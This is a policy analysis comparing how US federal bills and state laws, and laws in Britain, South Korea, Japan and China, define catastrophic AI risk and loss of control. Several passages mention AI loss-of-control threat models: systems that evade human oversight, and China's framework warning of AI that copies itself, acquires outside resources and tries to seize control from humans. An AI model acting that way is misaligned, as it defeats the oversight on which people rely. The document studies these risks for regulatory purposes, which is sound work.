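In 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to suspend nearly all state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. The leading House bill in 2026 would still override the states' catastrophic-risk laws, but it would also copy their definition of catastrophic risk into federal law. Members of both parties used the term "catastrophic risk" in their 2026 bills. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so they show only what wording legislators think Congress would pass.

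### Overriding the states without a replacement

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. It did not cover general laws, such as those against fraud, but it made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026) describes the moratorium in *Congress Should Do Something* as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

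The vote came a few weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and a week before Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill. These became the first catastrophic-risk laws, and the moratorium would probably have made both unenforceable. The lopsided result is weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophe, since Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, was mainly concerned about children and musicians.

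A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 worked indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it also directed White House officials to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy. The order reserved some subjects for the states, including child safety, but not catastrophic risk. A draft leaked in November had criticised California's new law, SB 53, as resting on speculation about catastrophe. The signed order dropped that passage and used Colorado's law on discrimination as its example, but SB 53 could still be challenged in court or preempted.

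The White House published its recommendations in March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, a ban that would cover most of SB 53's requirements, and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Like the moratorium, it would have removed the state definitions without creating similar federal duties for developers.

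Courts have had little role so far. xAI's April 2026 suit concerned the duty to prevent discrimination under Colorado law, and no company or federal agency appears to have brought a comparable case against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Some of the companies with the most reason to sue, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had supported at least one such law.

### Five federal texts

| Text | Central term | Models or companies covered | Main duty | Effect on state law |
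|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Adverse AI incident | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Submit models for federal testing before release | No override |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; undergo outside audits | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
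| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Much the same, plus obeying emergency orders | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws; no published text |
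| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits | Do not build them | No reported override |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day SB 53 became law. The bill uses California's compute threshold, but its central term is "adverse AI incidents" rather than "catastrophic risk". The Department of Energy would test models for the likelihood of such incidents, which include loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A company that released a model without taking part in the testing would owe at least $1 million a day. This requirement is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because publishing a plan would not be enough for a company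 to release its model.

The next major bill, the Great American AI Act, borrowed terms from state law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the draft's thresholds as more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in California's definition. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. Before SB 53 was enacted, Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended it.

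On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a shorter version as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

Senate negotiators have considered a stricter duty, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks involve the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. California gave up a duty of care after the veto of SB 1047, and New York gave up a ban on releasing dangerous models, but both ideas have reappeared in these talks, which the Senate's Republican leadership is leading. The account comes from anonymous aides, another person close to the talks and a lobbyist. Cruz has publicly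 mentioned biological and nuclear threats, but it is unclear from this whether the draft would use the states' longer list or their casualty figure.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is meant to identify dangerous systems by their abilities, without first estimating the damage they might do. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. This is a serious problem if existing models already have the abilities the bill lists.

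### How the FRONTIER Act would change the definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps even incidental features of California's wording, such as the reference to theft "by false pretense" and the definition of a foundation model as one "designed for generality of output". But it also makes two important changes.

The House bill adds cyber weapons to the states' list of weapons. It also replaces the states' test of whether the model's help was expert-level with a test of whether that help was publicly available. These changes could close the gap in the state laws for cyberattacks that people supervise, because a model's step-by-step help with such an attack could qualify as help in developing a cyber weapon, but the bill does not define "cyber weapon".

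The second change is to the definition of a critical safety incident. California requires developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The House bill removes that condition. A developer would have to report a spy agency's theft of a frontier model even if nobody had used the stolen copy yet. The Hugging Face break-in, which California officials considered below their reporting threshold, would very likely count as a loss of control. Like California's law, the bill does not define "loss of control", so companies could still disagree about small cases, such as a model that briefly reaches a website it should not.

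The bill also changes which companies have the heavier duties. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would qualify, although its revenue would be far below California's threshold. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess its safety work.

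The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though such improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

### When is a risk acceptable?

The House bill comes closer than the state laws to setting a maximum level of risk, because the verification organisation must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In simplified form, a model passes if

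expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

A company that refused to install the $2 million safety filter in the earlier example would look negligent, but its model could still pass the federal test. Without the filter, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster makes the model's total expected harm $10 million a year, so the model would pass if its benefits were worth $500 million. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, so profits for a company and its customers could outweigh a danger to people who never use the model.

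The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state official has this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue after that only if the Secretary made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

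However, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk too loosely, as one that is "present or impending." A catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so a model with a material one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster years from now could be said to present such a risk today. A judge would probably expect more urgency, since Congress would otherwise have had no reason to add the word "imminent."

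The emergency section would limit the president as well as companies. According to Bullock, the administration used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access altogether. Under the House bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure, which includes a hearing and court review. Officials could still try to cite another reason, such as ordinary export policy.

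### Which state laws would survive?

The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office told reporters that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice rather than at its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden child-safety laws for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

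The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override, covering three subjects tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The narrowing won over some opponents, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. But the new override has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years.

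The bill is also ambiguous about whether it would override existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. "Enforce" suggests that the override covers existing laws, but "new" could limit it to later ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the override as applying to new state laws. The sponsors' summary suggests that existing laws are covered too, but courts give such documents limited weight. Adding one sentence to the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

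California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. Neither the state's whistleblower protections nor a duty like the one in SB 1047 to take reasonable care against catastrophe clearly falls under any of the three subjects. States could not require a licence or outside certification before release, but they might still be able to pass a stricter safety duty than any they have now. A clause meant to give developers one national standard could therefore lead state legislators to favour liability over paperwork requirements.

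### One national standard or fifty possible ones

Supporters of a federal override usually argue first that differing state rules are a burden. Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Ball, a former White House adviser, makes the same case in a draft statute and adds that conflicting rules fragment safety practices and hurt start-ups. An article in Lawfare distinguishes developing a model, which affects the whole country, from using one in a school or hospital, which is often a local matter.

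The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weak for catastrophic risk, because the three states already share a definition of it. Where their requirements differ, a company could meet most of them by following the strictest version.

The federal government's greater capacity to enforce rules is a better reason for a federal law. Bullock argues that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will compete to cause those companies the least trouble, and that Illinois lacks the staff and legal powers to stop them. He also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. Under the House bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer that fell short could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce these rules.

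These powers would have little effect if officials did not use them, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the scheme, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Large developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, while the clause overriding state laws has no delayed start. If that clause covers existing state laws, companies could go at least a year without a binding duty to publish a framework or follow one.

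The main objection concerns future state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling". States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and California's legislators were already reconsidering SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. If Congress set the rules in 2026 and then stopped legislating, states could not fill new gaps in the rules on disclosure or incident reporting. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the new bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

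Congress could set a federal minimum and let states go further, as it did for medical privacy. Large developers would not get the certainty of a single standard that they want, but a weak federal agency would do less damage. Bullock instead favours having Congress override state rules only on subjects where it creates robust federal ones. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that. Enacting it would keep a binding American definition of catastrophic risk, whereas the moratorium would have left none that applied to AI developers.

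### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by the November 2026 elections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models. In mid-September Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan call for House leaders to act immediately.

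Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Casar named a ban on AI systems that build better AI as a priority for the next Congress, a narrower aim than outlawing superintelligence. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. By then the RAISE Act and parts of the Illinois law will be in force alongside SB 53, so a new federal override would displace duties that companies are already carrying out in three states.

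## What other governments wrote: the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and China

The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and China have all published official texts on AI risk since 2024, but none of the main texts makes a developer's legal duty depend on a term like "catastrophic risk". South Korea comes closest, with safety duties that begin at a compute threshold. China's guidance describes loss of control vividly but is not binding. Japan's AI law uses almost none of these terms, and the United Kingdom had not introduced its promised law on the most powerful models by early December 2026.

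| Text | Does a term for very large harm appear? | Is it defined? | Does a duty depend on it? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government statements, October 2026 | Yes, "loss of control" | Only in a press release | No | A state institute tests models, with developers' consent |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | No, but the rules refer to broad and serious effects on life and safety | Partly, through a compute threshold | Yes, on the threshold and the conditions attached to it | Fines suspended for at least the first year |
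| Japan's AI promotion law | No | No | No | No |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Yes, "loss of control" | Described, with examples | No | It guides the writing of technical standards |

### Britain's missing law

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. Once in government, Labour repeated the promise in that July's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but listed no bill to carry it out. Ministers then repeatedly postponed introducing one. British newspapers reported in early 2025 that this was partly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration.

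The AI Safety Institute grew out of the 2023 taskforce. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, so the new name is weak evidence of a change in policy.

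The British government kept using the term "loss of control" after it changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, although the risk was not among Kyle's main examples. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release issued jointly with the institute and other bodies, describes "AI loss of control risk" as the risk that autonomous systems "evade human oversight". American officials had left this risk out when they renamed their own institute.

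By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and disbanded the department responsible for AI, a decision that members of the House of Lords questioned in July, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. That month a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

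The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further on 12 October, promising in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's written statement to Parliament the same day, was more specific. It proposed to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". One idea was to have organisations report near misses, whereas California generally requires a report of lost control only after someone has been hurt.

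A week later the government proposed an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from happening again, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. On this reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and the government could inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions.

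Smith was arguing against the amendment and may have overstated its reach. But if the broad reading is right, a developer's duties would depend on who relies on its model rather than on the compute used to train it. The law could cover a modest model that ran part of the power grid, but would not cover a far more capable one that no essential service used. The American state laws have the opposite gap, since they probably exclude an accident in which a model wrecks a power company's equipment.

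### Would a British law cost access to models?

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. A developer can refuse to let it test a new model, can keep an incident to itself, and can release a model that the institute considers dangerous.

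The committee's recommendations included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would be closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing. He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The day before, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had warned of potentially catastrophic risks and urged developers to allow independent tests before release. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*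 (Faisal, 2026) reported both remarks. A senior British official could therefore still use the word "catastrophic", but it had no legal consequence.

The evidence for Reynolds's argument is mixed. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding law on these models and Britain does not, so the four-point difference is a rough guide to the effect such a law might have, though other European rules probably explain part of it. These figures suggest that a law would delay a few more models but would not cut Britain off from them, although companies might be more willing to leave Britain than the EU because its market is smaller.

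Britain's present access is not secure either. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks negotiating with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The institute was then able to evaluate Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. A law might give Britain more leverage in such talks or make companies less willing to cooperate. The absence of a duty is a policy choice, since British legal drafting would not prevent Parliament from defining a frontier model or a catastrophic risk.

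### South Korea: a duty without the word

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by presidential decree. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science minister.

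The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American state laws. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. These extra conditions make South Korea's category narrower than California's or the EU's, and the science ministry indicated in January 2026 that no model yet met all of them.

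The act does not mention catastrophe. The closest it comes is the condition about broad and serious effects, which sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. That condition's reference to fundamental rights is closer to the EU's definition of systemic risk than to California's list of weapons and crimes.

Most of the act's other duties concern "high-impact AI", meaning systems used in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Earlier Korean bills had called similar systems "high-risk". The two terms are also different in Korean, so legislators, not translators, chose the milder one. But the word *wiheom* in Article 32 can mean either "risk" or "danger", so an English version that has companies "mitigating risks" may sound more like a Californian or European law than the original does.

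Korean statutes routinely leave technical figures to decrees, which is why the act itself contains no compute threshold. The government can therefore change the figure without a vote in the legislature, while California's officials can only recommend a change.

The penalties are deliberately weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglected its safety duty would be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to comply. Some companies and legislators wanted to postpone the act because of concerns about competitiveness. In response, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, but it kept the starting date and the safety duty.

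### Japan: a law to promote AI

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI research and use, and it sets up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. One of its principles states that improper development or use of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The law does not mention mass casualties or loss of control, and it has no category for frontier models.

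Japan's law requires companies to cooperate with government measures and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no penalties. It calls for the "appropriate" development and use of AI. The Japanese word, *tekisei*, can also mean "proper", and it covers some of what other governments would call "safe". Translating it as "safe" would make the law seem closer to the Bletchley Declaration than it is.

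The omission does not mean that Japanese officials rejected the idea of extreme risk. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct covers models that copy themselves, as well as weapons. In April 2024, a year before it passed the law, the government repeated the process's principles for advanced AI systems in its voluntary guidelines for business. It also opened an AI safety institute that year.

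Legal style explains part of this. Japanese "basic" and promotion laws often set general aims and leave the details to plans and guidelines, which companies tend to follow even without penalties. But Japan also has many strict statutes, such as those on medicines and nuclear power. The government wanted more investment in AI and wider use of it, and chose a form of law that would not discourage either.

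### China: vivid guidance and different binding rules

China's official terms are the hardest to compare with English ones. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, with its own English translation. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so "AI Security Governance Framework" would be an equally correct translation. The change from "safety" to "security" that attracted so much attention in London and Washington would be hard to express with *anquan*.

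The 2024 framework is more explicit about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed. In the official translation, it warns of future AI systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". It also describes how AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order covers nearly the same dangers.

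Version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, gives loss of control more prominence by adding a principle of trustworthy use and the prevention of *shikong*, literally "losing control". It uses the word both for AI escaping human control and for knowledge of weapons spreading beyond anyone's control. An English reader might therefore take "loss of control" in the passage on weapons to mean a rogue model, but the concern there is mostly about people misusing AI.

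The new version also sorts risks into levels. The highest is called *tebie zhongda*, roughly "especially major", a term from China's system for classifying emergencies. Translating it as "catastrophic" would suggest a link to the American definition that is not in the Chinese text. The national emergency plan of February 2025 also lists AI among the sources of danger that officials should monitor.

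The framework passes the first two tests fairly well but fails the third because it is guidance with no penalties. China does have binding rules on AI. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules give the state considerable control over public chatbots, but they focus on matters such as political content, personal data and discrimination. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not define catastrophic risk or set a compute threshold.

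The framework isn't legally binding, partly because Chinese regulators often try out ideas in guidance and technical standards before they write binding rules. The order in which they acted reflects policy, since they set binding rules on what chatbots could tell the public two years before they made preventing loss of control a principle of their guidance.
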